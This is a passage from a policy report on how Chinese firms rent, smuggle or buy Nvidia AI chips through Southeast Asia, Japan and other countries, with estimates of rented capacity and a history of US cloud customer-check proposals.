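Tencent doesn't deal with Datasection directly. Datasection's accounts for the year to March 2026 list NauNau Japan, a Tokyo company, as the customer behind 30.5 billion yen of revenue, almost all of its AI business's revenue, according to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*. Datasection describes the final user as one of the world's largest cloud providers but does not name it, citing confidentiality. The accounts therefore show that a very large user uses an intermediary, but the identification of that user as Tencent depends on the newspaper's sources.

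Tencent also has a deal with the American company Oracle for 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asian data centers, according to a Financial Times report cited by Downing. It is the largest rental in the table, and the US government can easily question Oracle about it. ByteDance and Alibaba were pursuing similar long leases, while MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, rents computing power in China and abroad.

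Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, turned to Europe for computing power after the White House said Moonshot had used Blackwell chips at a facility in Thailand. One source said the talks covered clusters of at least 8,000 Blackwells, which Moonshot wanted for inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests). Another source told CNBC of a proposal for Moonshot to pay 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer would. A larger prepayment increases L, the amount a renter loses if the provider cuts it off, so Moonshot would have borne more of the risk that a rule change would end the contract.

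Tom's Hardware reported in early 2026 that Chinese developers had also explored renting Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. The talks took place months before Rubin began shipping. They do not amount to a deal, but they show that demand for rented chips would carry over to a new generation.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming company. It began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to Head Topics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*. According to its filings, its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from zero to $294 million. It advertised H100 servers and racks of Blackwell chips for rent. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the company supplied Chinese customers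 from data centers in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia.

Renting to Chinese customers did not break US law at the time. US officials have been investigating whether Megaspeed sent chips on to China without a license, and whether it was in practice a Chinese company despite its Singapore registration. US export rules treat a company headquartered in China much as if it were located there, so if Megaspeed was in practice Chinese, it needed licenses for the chips even if they never left Malaysia.

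The main public evidence of onward shipment is Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported far more Nvidia hardware than appeared to be running in the company's known data centers. Bloomberg counted at least $4.6 billion of imports between 2023 and November 2025. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) summarizes the finding. The gap is suspicious, but servers can also sit in warehouses while they wait for power, or run in buildings that reporters don't know about.

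The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department that Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* summarizes. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. It had announced no charges when the statement was issued in mid-November 2026.

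BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List a week later. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim to have proved that diversion occurred. Reuters reported that one of the companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues.

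It isn't clear how much the listing changes. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council under President Biden, argued that it would have almost no effect, because BIS left out a designation that extends such listings to chips made abroad, and Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees in part, because a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and BIS will now deny license applications from Megaspeed by default.

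In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs began investigating possible false declarations about server purchases under Singaporean law, without a request from any other country, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The companies had sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and police are checking whether the servers then went elsewhere. In February 2026, the police concluded that there was insufficient evidence against Huang, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning because they judged that she had played down her role at the company. Megaspeed and six other people remain under investigation.

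Business filings show that she stopped being managing director in November 2023, but the US statement describes her as chief executive in June 2025. A provider or bank that relied on the filings would have missed the person American investigators treated as in charge.

Malaysian police have been investigating since April 2025, but the home minister declined to say whether they had found evidence, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026). The trade ministry is checking with customs whether Megaspeed's local affiliate, Speedmatrix, re-exported any chips. The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* explains that Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips and began requiring one to re-export American chips only in July 2025. Much of the suspect period came before then.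 The ministry also denied ever clearing Megaspeed and said its visits to the data centers were routine.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to inventory its GPUs but hasn't disclosed how many it owns. Until someone publishes a count, the evidence shows that Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of chips and rented computing power to Chinese companies, but not that any chips went to China.

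Press reports that American officials suspect Alice Huang of spying for China are unproven, and Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage. The same articles often mention a separate case, in which Singapore has charged five people and six companies over alleged fraud in buying servers. That case centers on a different supplier, Aperia International, and proves nothing about Megaspeed. Prosecutors charged Aperia and three other companies in July over alleged false representations, and in November they charged two companies that had bought 917 servers from Aperia. Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026) announced the latest charges.

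### "Cannot buy" and "will not buy"

These rentals show that renting can replace ownership at a large scale. Companies with valuable secrets trained flagship models on rented machines despite the practical drawbacks and the risk of exposing data to a provider. Providers were willing to build for a single customer and to borrow heavily to do it. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, expects remote access to supply about a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

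These cases provide almost no evidence on whether governance features drive buyers away. ByteDance could not choose between a governed B200 in Beijing and an ungoverned one in Malaysia, because US rules kept every B200 out of Beijing. In the earlier cases, the renters also could not have been avoiding governance features, because Nvidia's location software appeared only in December 2025. Indosat had bought its racks in mid-2024, and the Malaysian hard drives had become news in June 2025.

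Firms barred from buying the chips also have worse alternatives to renting than firms that are only reluctant to buy them. A Chinese developer's alternative to renting a Blackwell might be a smuggled server at about five times the normal price, while a Japanese bank that dislikes location checks can buy the chip at the normal price and put up with a small nuisance. Even if every barred firm rented, it wouldn't follow that even 1% of reluctant firms would.

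A deal would show real aversion to governed chips only if the company could lawfully have bought one, rejected it because of the governance, and rented an ungoverned chip instead. None of the reported deals meets these conditions. This is weak evidence that such companies don't exist, because compulsory location checks are only weeks old and firms rarely explain why they rent. Tan infers that Chinese renters prefer third countries to the United States because they fear American intelligence. This comes somewhat closer, since it suggests that oversight influences where firms rent, but these firms could not have bought the chips.

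### China's objection to the H20

The Chinese government came closest to refusing chips on governance grounds. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to satisfy US export limits. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and relented in July. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors". The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them off remotely was mature.

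Nvidia denied that its chips contained any such function, and the Chinese government has published no evidence that the H20 did, so the objection was to features that Beijing suspected or expected. Officials still discouraged companies from buying the chip, especially for government work, and sales fell. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, most of it before the American ban, but only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, when sales were legal again.

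The drop is a poor measure of how much buyers dislike governance, because Beijing had other motives. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders had taken offense at Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remark that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. The newspaper also reported that in September the regulator told companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, after officials had concluded that Chinese chips were now about as good. That order was industrial policy and would have made sense even if nobody had proposed a tracking feature.

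The companies seem to have been much less worried than their government about a hidden off switch in Nvidia's chips. Renting the chips in Malaysia would not have protected them, since a chip that shuts down stops working for its renter too, yet they kept training their best models on rented Nvidia chips abroad. The Financial Times' sources traced the increase in offshore training to the American ban in April, more than three months before the Chinese objection.

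Instead of using the H20, Chinese companies trained models on Nvidia chips abroad and increasingly ran finished models on Chinese-made chips at home. If the objection changed anything, it moved some work to domestic chips.

### Smuggled, domestic and permitted chips

Many barred companies used means other than renting. In the Hindustan Times article on Chinese AI firms, industry insiders said China has several large computing clusters built with smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips, but that these fall far short of what training requires. Blackwell B300s also turned up in a data center used by China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

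American prosecutors have produced firmer evidence than reporters can about how such chips travel, although much of it is untested in court. The Justice and Commerce departments said in November 2026 that they had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, over semiconductors worth billions of dollars. In one case, officers arrested four people in November 2025 over an alleged ring that sent hundreds of Nvidia GPUs to China (Gerut, 2025, *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*). Another case includes messages that a New York marketing executive allegedly sent to his business partner in 2024 (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

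DeepSeek is the main example of a Chinese developer that has relied on computing power at home instead of renting it abroad. It built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the American bans took effect, and Huawei has stationed a team of engineers at its headquarters in Hangzhou. People familiar with the matter told reporters in November 2026 that DeepSeek was training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. If V5 performs well, domestic chips will look much more like a substitute for rented ones in the most demanding work. However, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed the same month that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If he is right about DeepSeek, it either rented the chips or used smuggled ones, but his claim as reported doesn't establish which.

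Many more companies bought the chips Nvidia was still allowed to sell them. Chinese firms bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards in 2026, according to Downing, and ordered more than 6 million of the newer RTX Pro 5500, at least twice as many as Nvidia could reportedly make in 2027. These cards suit simpler work than training a large model. The demand suggests that Chinese buyers do not distrust American chips as such, since Beijing had told them a year earlier to avoid a similar card.

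Licensed sales of stronger chips could provide a better test by showing how many Chinese companies would still rather rent when they can buy. Once the chips that the Commerce Department has already approved for Chinese buyers ship, some of these companies will be able to own powerful American chips on terms set by the US government.

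## How much capacity is rented, and where it gathers

Rentals described in press reports add up to about 160,000 chips, including some that may never get past plans or talks. If all were B200s, they would equal about 370,000 H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total computing power. Estimates of everything Chinese firms rent abroad are nearly twice as high, but they are rough because data centers almost never publicly name their tenants.

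### Estimates of the total

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access would supply about a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of the year. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), which draws on Deutsche Welle, gives the share as 24 percent, with three quarters of the capacity in Southeast Asia. IFP forecast a rise to 31 percent by the end of 2027, but that was before the US rule of November. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* cites slightly different IFP numbers, with a share of 23 percent rising to 32 percent and about two thirds of the capacity in Southeast Asia. The difference hardly matters, since IFP itself called this capacity hard to measure. Cloud providers rarely reveal who their customers are or how much each one uses, and Chinese companies reveal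 very little.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, counting domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and computing power reached through the cloud. A second ChinaTalk analysis, based on how much computing power China's AI industry would need, reached almost the same number, but its author admitted to a lot of "vibes-based guessing" and warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match. IFP's 24 percent share of that total is about 670,000 H100-equivalents, or between 430,000 and 1.15 million across ChinaTalk's range.

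*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, starts instead from the total supply of chips. American cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. After setting aside what American AI developers rent, the post estimates that Chinese firms could be using between 670,000 and 9 million of the rest. The upper figure is more than three times ChinaTalk's total for all of China, so it is only an arithmetic upper limit. The lower figure matches the calculation above, probably by coincidence.

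The research organization Epoch AI publishes widely used counts of AI chips, but they don't fill this gap. Its *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, so a cluster that Tencent rents from Oracle would count as Oracle's. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* confirms that the explorer's totals for China leave out foreign cloud capacity rented by Chinese companies. *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a separate dataset on chip use, but it covers only the world's leading AI developers.

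Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The estimate excludes capacity rented abroad. Chinese firms therefore seem to get about as much computing power from smuggled chips as from rented ones, and customer checks at cloud providers would affect only the rented ones.

### Server imports

Trade records have an advantage over these estimates because governments collect them every month, whether or not companies are willing to discuss their customers. Much of the world's AI hardware is exported from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* compares Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia in the same month of three different years.

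| Month | Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia | US controls on chips for China at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | $3.4 million | First limits, from October 2022 |
| March 2024 | $402 million | Wider limits, from October 2023 |
| March 2025 | $1.87 billion | The same, with the H20 still on sale |

The increase continued in April 2025, when the US government blocked the H20. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) puts Malaysia's GPU imports from Taiwan at $6.45 billion for the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. The monthly average was about four times that of 2024. Nvidia's worldwide revenue grew by 65 percent in the year to January 2026, so Malaysia's imports were growing much faster than the market.

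These records can't show how many of the machines were AI servers, because the customs codes put an AI server and a cheap laptop in the same category. The sources also disagree. For March 2025, Tom's Hardware reports $1.87 billion and TrendForce reports $2.4 billion. TrendForce's GPU figures come from a post on X that cites Taiwanese government data. Buyers also had reasons unrelated to China to hurry in early 2025. Washington was preparing tariffs on chips, and a Biden administration rule due to take effect in May would have limited exports to countries such as Malaysia. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* named Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, among the places the rule might affect.

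There is much less data on the other three countries. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* puts 2023 server imports at $1.5 billion for Thailand and $1.3 billion for Singapore. Its series ends that year, before most of the growth in Malaysia, and there seems to be no comparable public series for Indonesia. The claim that chips moved to Southeast Asia after the US controls therefore rests mostly on data from Malaysia.

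Malaysia's data centers could hold the hardware the country imported. TrendForce's import figures for January 2024 to April 2025 total $11.3 billion. At $500,000 for an eight-chip server, that is about 180,000 chips, which would need about 360 megawatts at 2 kilowatts each. The data centers have about 1,400 megawatts of capacity.

But some of the chips that arrive in Malaysia later leave. In late November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte traced a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer that had legally received it as a sample a year earlier, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The rack would have appeared in Taiwan's statistics as an export to Malaysia. Malaysia already required permits for re-exports when the rack left, but its government admits that it lacks specific laws to stop such shipments.

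Epoch AI tried to measure server smuggling by comparing Chinese and Malaysian trade records. Every server that goes from Malaysia to China should appear as an export in Malaysia's records and an import in China's. *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling, because a smuggler has to deceive Malaysian customs but may have no reason to deceive Chinese customs. It also has innocent explanations. For example, importing countries usually credit goods to the country that made them, so a server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong can appear as an import from Malaysia in China's records and an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. Investigators have traced only a tiny part of the gap. C4ADS (2026) identified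 50 shipments of restricted GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in all.

Goods in transit cause the opposite problem, overcounting. Taipei Times (2025) describes servers that went from Singapore to Malaysia in the case that led to fraud charges in Singapore. If both countries record such a server as an import, adding their totals counts it twice.

### Nvidia's bills to Singapore

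The share of Nvidia's revenue billed to customers with Singapore addresses rose from 8 percent to 22 percent after the US controls began, according to a JPMorgan report summarized by NDTV Profit. Nvidia stopped disclosing this share in July 2025. Asia Times describes Singapore as Nvidia's second-largest market, accounting for about a fifth of its $215.9 billion in revenue for the year to January 2026.

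A fifth would be $43 billion, which at the same price per server as before would buy nearly 700,000 chips. Those chips would need about 1.4 gigawatts of power. Singapore has an estimated 1.6 gigawatts in more than 70 facilities, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. A single year of Nvidia's "Singapore" sales would fill almost all of that capacity, which also has to run the country's banks, phone networks and websites, so most of the chips must be somewhere else.

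A billing address records only who pays the invoice. A multinational company can pay through a Singapore office and have the servers delivered to Malaysia, Japan or Texas. Firms hiding a Chinese buyer might do the same, and both practices would raise Singapore's share of revenue in the same way. The rise from 8 to 22 percent is therefore a reason to ask where the chips went, but it isn't evidence of how many chips Singapore's data centers hold or Chinese firms rent.

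### Buildings and their tenants

Malaysia's data center plans are very large, but most have not been built. The trade minister said in November 2026 that the country had 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of 23.5 gigawatts (The Straits Times, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). That count covers all approved projects, of which 55 are operating, and the pipeline with a secured electricity supply is 12.3 gigawatts (The Business Times, *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*). *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts all the data centers in China at a little over 24 gigawatts and those in the rest of the Asia-Pacific region at about 15. Malaysia is unlikely to build nearly as much as China has. Of 27 new sites, 16 are in Johor.

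The bank Natixis estimated in November 2026, counting known owners and known tenants, that 32 percent of live data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia was linked to China. The share would be 63 percent if every unknown tenant were Chinese, because Natixis could not identify the tenants of nearly a third of the capacity. It put the share above 45 percent in Malaysia and Thailand and at around 15 percent in Singapore.

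These percentages don't measure rented AI chips, because a Chinese-owned data center counts even if its customers are Malaysian shops, and so does a building full of ordinary servers for video or online retail. Alibaba's cloud business, for example, runs six data centers in Malaysia. Natixis also found that landlords who lease out space own 84 percent of the region's data centers, whereas American companies built 48 percent of US capacity for their own use. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026), which summarizes the research, describes Chinese firms as dominating the region's market for rented chips. That may well be right, but in the bank's base case about two thirds of all capacity has no known Chinese link.

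People in the industry guess that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. That is close to Natixis's figure and compatible with IFP's. Three quarters of 670,000 H100-equivalents would be about 220,000 B200s, which would use some 440 megawatts, less than the 700 that make up half of Malaysia's capacity. Analysts and industry insiders read the same news, though, so agreement between their estimates is weak confirmation.

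Academic maps cover more countries but identify even fewer users. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputers and about 2 percent of the chips that Nvidia designed for China. It can show which country a cluster is in, but not who logs in to it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviews 775 data center projects outside the United States. By value, American companies operated 48 percent of them and Chinese companies 5 percent. The Chinese share includes sites inside China and is probably an underestimate, according to the paper. The researchers couldn't identify the operator for 53 percent of the projects, and tenants are much harder to identify than operators.

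### Weak oversight or cheap power

Malaysia fits the definition of a permissive jurisdiction because it doesn't require data centers to disclose their end users. On December 1 the trade minister told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Singapore, where police have charged people over server purchases, has about a third of Malaysia's China-linked share. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the customers with the most to hide seek out the least supervised places.

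The same pattern would be likely even if nobody cared about supervision. ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts, more than 4 percent of Singapore's total data center capacity. An analysis by the research firm DC Byte, summarized in w.media's *Southeast Asia has overtaken Northeast Asia, ANZ in data center growth*, found that large projects had moved to neighboring countries because of Singapore's limits on land, power and water and its stricter environmental requirements. Johor offers cheap electricity and good connections to undersea cables. According to TechNode Global, Thailand has attracted builders with access to power and cables and a pilot program, open since January 2026, that lets data centers buy up to 2 gigawatts directly from renewable generators. CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, lists data localization laws, which require companies to keep data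 in the country, among the main causes of the region's growth.

The American tenants are the best evidence that the boom did not depend on lax rules. Tan counts more than $21 billion of investment by large American cloud companies in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, says the builders it follows work mainly for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. These companies already answer to US regulators, so they would gain little from a landlord that doesn't check its tenants.

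This doesn't explain why the Chinese share differs so much between neighbors. Chinese firms have also rented in Japan and from Oracle, and Moonshot held talks in Europe, so they were clearly willing to use places with more capable regulators. Until November 2026 renting abroad was legal almost anywhere, so they had little to gain from weak supervision. Nearly all the available figures come from that period, and may therefore understate how strongly lax oversight will attract customers now that many need a provider that has a US license or ignores the rule.

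### What an estimate of leakage would need

To measure leakage, a researcher would need to know who uses the chips, not just how many Chinese tenants are in Johor, since customs records don't distinguish imports by Google from imports for ByteDance. They would also need figures from before and after a rule changed, and a comparison country that had the same cheap power and AI boom but that the rule did not affect. Without the comparison, they could attribute all of Malaysia's growth after 2022 to US controls, although some of it would have happened anyway.

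| Source | Identifies the user | Covers a rule change | Allows comparison between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's export records | No | Yes | Yes |
| Epoch AI's chip import estimates | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | No | Yes | Yes, but with 10 to 20 percent coverage |
| Natixis's capacity estimate | For about two thirds of capacity | No, one date only | Yes, but only four countries |

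No published study appears to combine dates, countries and users. The trade records have dates and countries but no users, and Natixis lists some users but for only one date. Epoch's import estimates come closest to a usable base. They put 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries combined. A good estimate would need to break that remainder down by tenant.

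Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but not to several of their neighbors. This difference may help researchers a little. If imports into Vietnam or India jump while Malaysia's fall, that would be fair evidence of leakage from the shipping requirement. The limit on renting to Chinese firms is harder to study because it covers data centers everywhere outside the United States. Chinese companies can still lease data centers in the United States, according to The Straits Times, but the American market is far larger than Malaysia's and makes a poor comparison.

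A rule that imposed governance features on some buyers and not others would be even more useful, because it could show whether lawful buyers avoid governed chips. Nvidia came close to doing this in early November, when it asked Southeast Asian cloud companies to install its tracking software before it asked other foreign neoclouds. But the gap lasted only a few weeks, and the US rule took effect during that time, so nobody could tell whether the software or the rule had driven a customer away.

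The missing tenant records exist. Landlords have the leases, and banks that lend against a data center usually want to know who will pay the rent. Natixis counts $48 billion of syndicated loans for the region's data centers since 2023. Nvidia collects some customer information from its cloud partners, and Malaysia's trade minister has asked the company to share it. Any of these sources could settle in a few weeks what outside researchers have to infer from shipping data, but the companies that hold the records have commercial reasons to keep them private, and Malaysian law doesn't oblige the data centers to hand them over.

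## Customer-check rules for cloud providers, from proposal to law

Since 2021, US officials and researchers have proposed several ways to make cloud providers identify their customers. Few have taken effect, partly because US export law deals with the movement of items, and renting out a chip doesn't move it.

### Why renting was not an export

The main export control statute lets the president control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of "items", which means goods, software and technology. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a cloud falls outside its export rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS likewise took the view that a foreign customer could use a program on an American server without an export taking place,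 as long as the customer could not download it or receive its code or a license key.

BIS treats information more strictly than computing power. Latham & Watkins gives the example of a company that backs up its emails on a foreign server. If the emails contain controlled technology, the company exports that technology once it gives someone abroad the means to read them. A Chinese engineer who opened a controlled chip design on a rented server would therefore have received an export, but the same engineer could train a model on thousands of controlled chips without receiving one.

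Under these opinions, a provider did not have to check anyone, however much computing power it rented out. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* notes that cloud companies had relied on this understanding for nearly twenty years. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) credits this understanding with the growth of firms in Southeast Asia and the Middle East that rent GPUs to customers in countries where the chips can't be sent. Some older limits did apply. For example, an American who helps with certain foreign activities may need a license even if no chip moves.

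### Egan and Heim's scheme

In July 2023 a bill in Congress proposed to ban support for the remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) argued that such a ban would reduce American cloud companies' market share and push China to develop its own chips or rent elsewhere. They wanted to keep Chinese customers on American clouds, where providers could cut them off, and to monitor the largest customers.

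The checks would apply to customers whose total computation reached the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. Providers could calculate this total from their billing records without looking at customers' data. If a customer bought computing time in stages, the provider would have to notice when the customer's total was approaching the threshold and check the customer before the total reached it.

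Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations by common estimates, which would take the 1,000 B200s in the earlier example about three and a half months at full speed. Egan and Heim expected the threshold to cover only a handful of models at first, from developers that could easily handle the paperwork, and more as training runs grew. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models at GPT-4's scale. Egan and Heim wanted regular reviews of the threshold. Better algorithms might justify lowering it, because a dangerous model would then need less computation, and better defenses might justify raising it.

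A provider would collect:

- the company's proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, directors and board members
- the name, aliases, nationality, date and place of birth, home address and identity number of each key manager and beneficial owner
- a general description of what the computing power is for
- details of anyone to whom the customer sublets it, where relevant

The provider would check customers' details against government registries and report customers that matched a high-risk profile. Some warning signs concern the customer's identity, such as being on the Entity List, having directors with ties to a country of concern, or having money from an unclear source. Others concern conduct, such as logging in from a country of concern, moving large amounts of data to or from it, or asking for much more computing power than the leading models need. A customer might also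 use its chips in a pattern typical of training after saying it would only run finished models.

The Malaysian rental of 2025 would have been a hard case for this scheme. The engineers brought their data by hand, so no large transfer crossed the network. They also worked on site, so their logins could have looked local. The lease was in a local company's name, which left the source of that company's money as the best clue. The job might not even have qualified for checks, because 300 servers with eight H100s each would need more than three months at full speed to match the total computation used to train GPT-4.

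Egan and Heim admit that a provider can ask about a customer's purpose more easily than it can verify the answer. Some providers sell "confidential computing", under which they technically cannot see the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest looking instead at the type of cluster, how its GPUs are connected and the hours of use, all of which the provider knows from the order. They also accept that the scheme would miss smaller dangerous models, some of which have already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons.

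Egan and Heim's account of banking suggests that enforcement matters as much as the text of a rule. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Customers also became more evasive, and some split large cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. Checks are also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022.

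In their comment to BIS two months later, Heim and Egan added a way to watch customers below the threshold. Every six months, American providers would tell the Commerce Department how much computing power customers in each region had contracted for. A sudden rise in small Chinese orders could mean that developers were splitting up large jobs, or sending small jobs abroad to free their chips at home for training. Heim and Egan would at first have denied large amounts of computing power only to companies on the Entity List. The government did not adopt their exact scheme, but a Commerce Department proposal the next month had several of the same elements.

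### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

The Commerce Department's proposed rule relied on two presidential orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names. President Biden signed the second, on AI, in October 2023.

The proposal would have required every American provider of cloud infrastructure to run a "customer identification program" for foreign customers. Providers would have had to record each customer's name, address, email, telephone number, source of payment and IP addresses, verify the customer's identity, and identify anyone who controlled a customer company or owned at least 25 percent of it. The requirement had no computing threshold, so it would have covered a student in Lisbon with a free trial as well as a company renting 10,000 GPUs. Providers would also have had to ask Americans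 some questions to find out which customers were foreign.

The proposal would also have required American providers to make sure that their foreign resellers ran the same checks, and to stop dealing with those that didn't.

Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer's deal that could result in the training of a large AI model useful for malicious hacking, within 15 days of the deal or of learning about it. Biden's order set an initial threshold of 10^26 operations, about five times the total used to train GPT-4. The Commerce Department could also have barred particular foreign persons from American cloud accounts, or put conditions on accounts from a whole country where many people supplied American cloud services to hackers. That power resembles the Financial Action Task Force's lists of countries with weak money-laundering controls, and is the clearest attempt in these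 texts to address permissive jurisdictions.

The proposal was broader than Egan and Heim's scheme but required less information about each customer. It would have recorded the identity of someone who rented a few servers to strip the safeguards from a published model, though a careful criminal might have given a false identity. Its main weakness was that it covered only American providers and their resellers. It would not have covered Datasection, Indosat or Aolani, which own the chips they rent out or planned to rent out. Among the reported rentals with a named provider, only Tencent's deal with Oracle involves an American provider. Industry groups also objected that identity checks would send ordinary foreign customers to non-American clouds.

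The Commerce Department appears never to have issued a final version. In June 2026 two members of Congress were still proposing to let providers report suspicious customers voluntarily, which would have made little sense if reporting were already compulsory. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs. He did not revoke his own 2021 order at the same time, so the department could in principle revive the identity checks.

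### The Diffusion Rule and the guidance of May 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in the last days of the Biden administration, checked the recipients of chips instead of the people who rent them. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes a worldwide license requirement whose terms depended on the destination, the amount of computing power and the recipient's security. Eighteen close allies could have received chips more or less freely, while most other countries would each have been limited to about 50,000 H100s through 2027 unless they qualified for more.

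The rule also had an allowance for small buyers. A company in one of those other countries could have received chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s or 750 B200s) without a license, and these chips would not have counted toward the national ceiling. The buyer would have had to certify that it was following the rules.

This allowance would have done little to stop renting. A buyer could have rented its 750 B200s to anyone it was otherwise free to serve. BIS would have known the buyer's name but not necessarily the renter's. The limit also applied to each company separately, so four companies with the same hidden owner could have received 3,000 B200s a year. The national ceiling, however, would have constrained very large deployments. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s equal about 82,000 H100s, more than the ceiling for all of Malaysia.

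In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Critics had called it too complicated and unfair to friendly countries. BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

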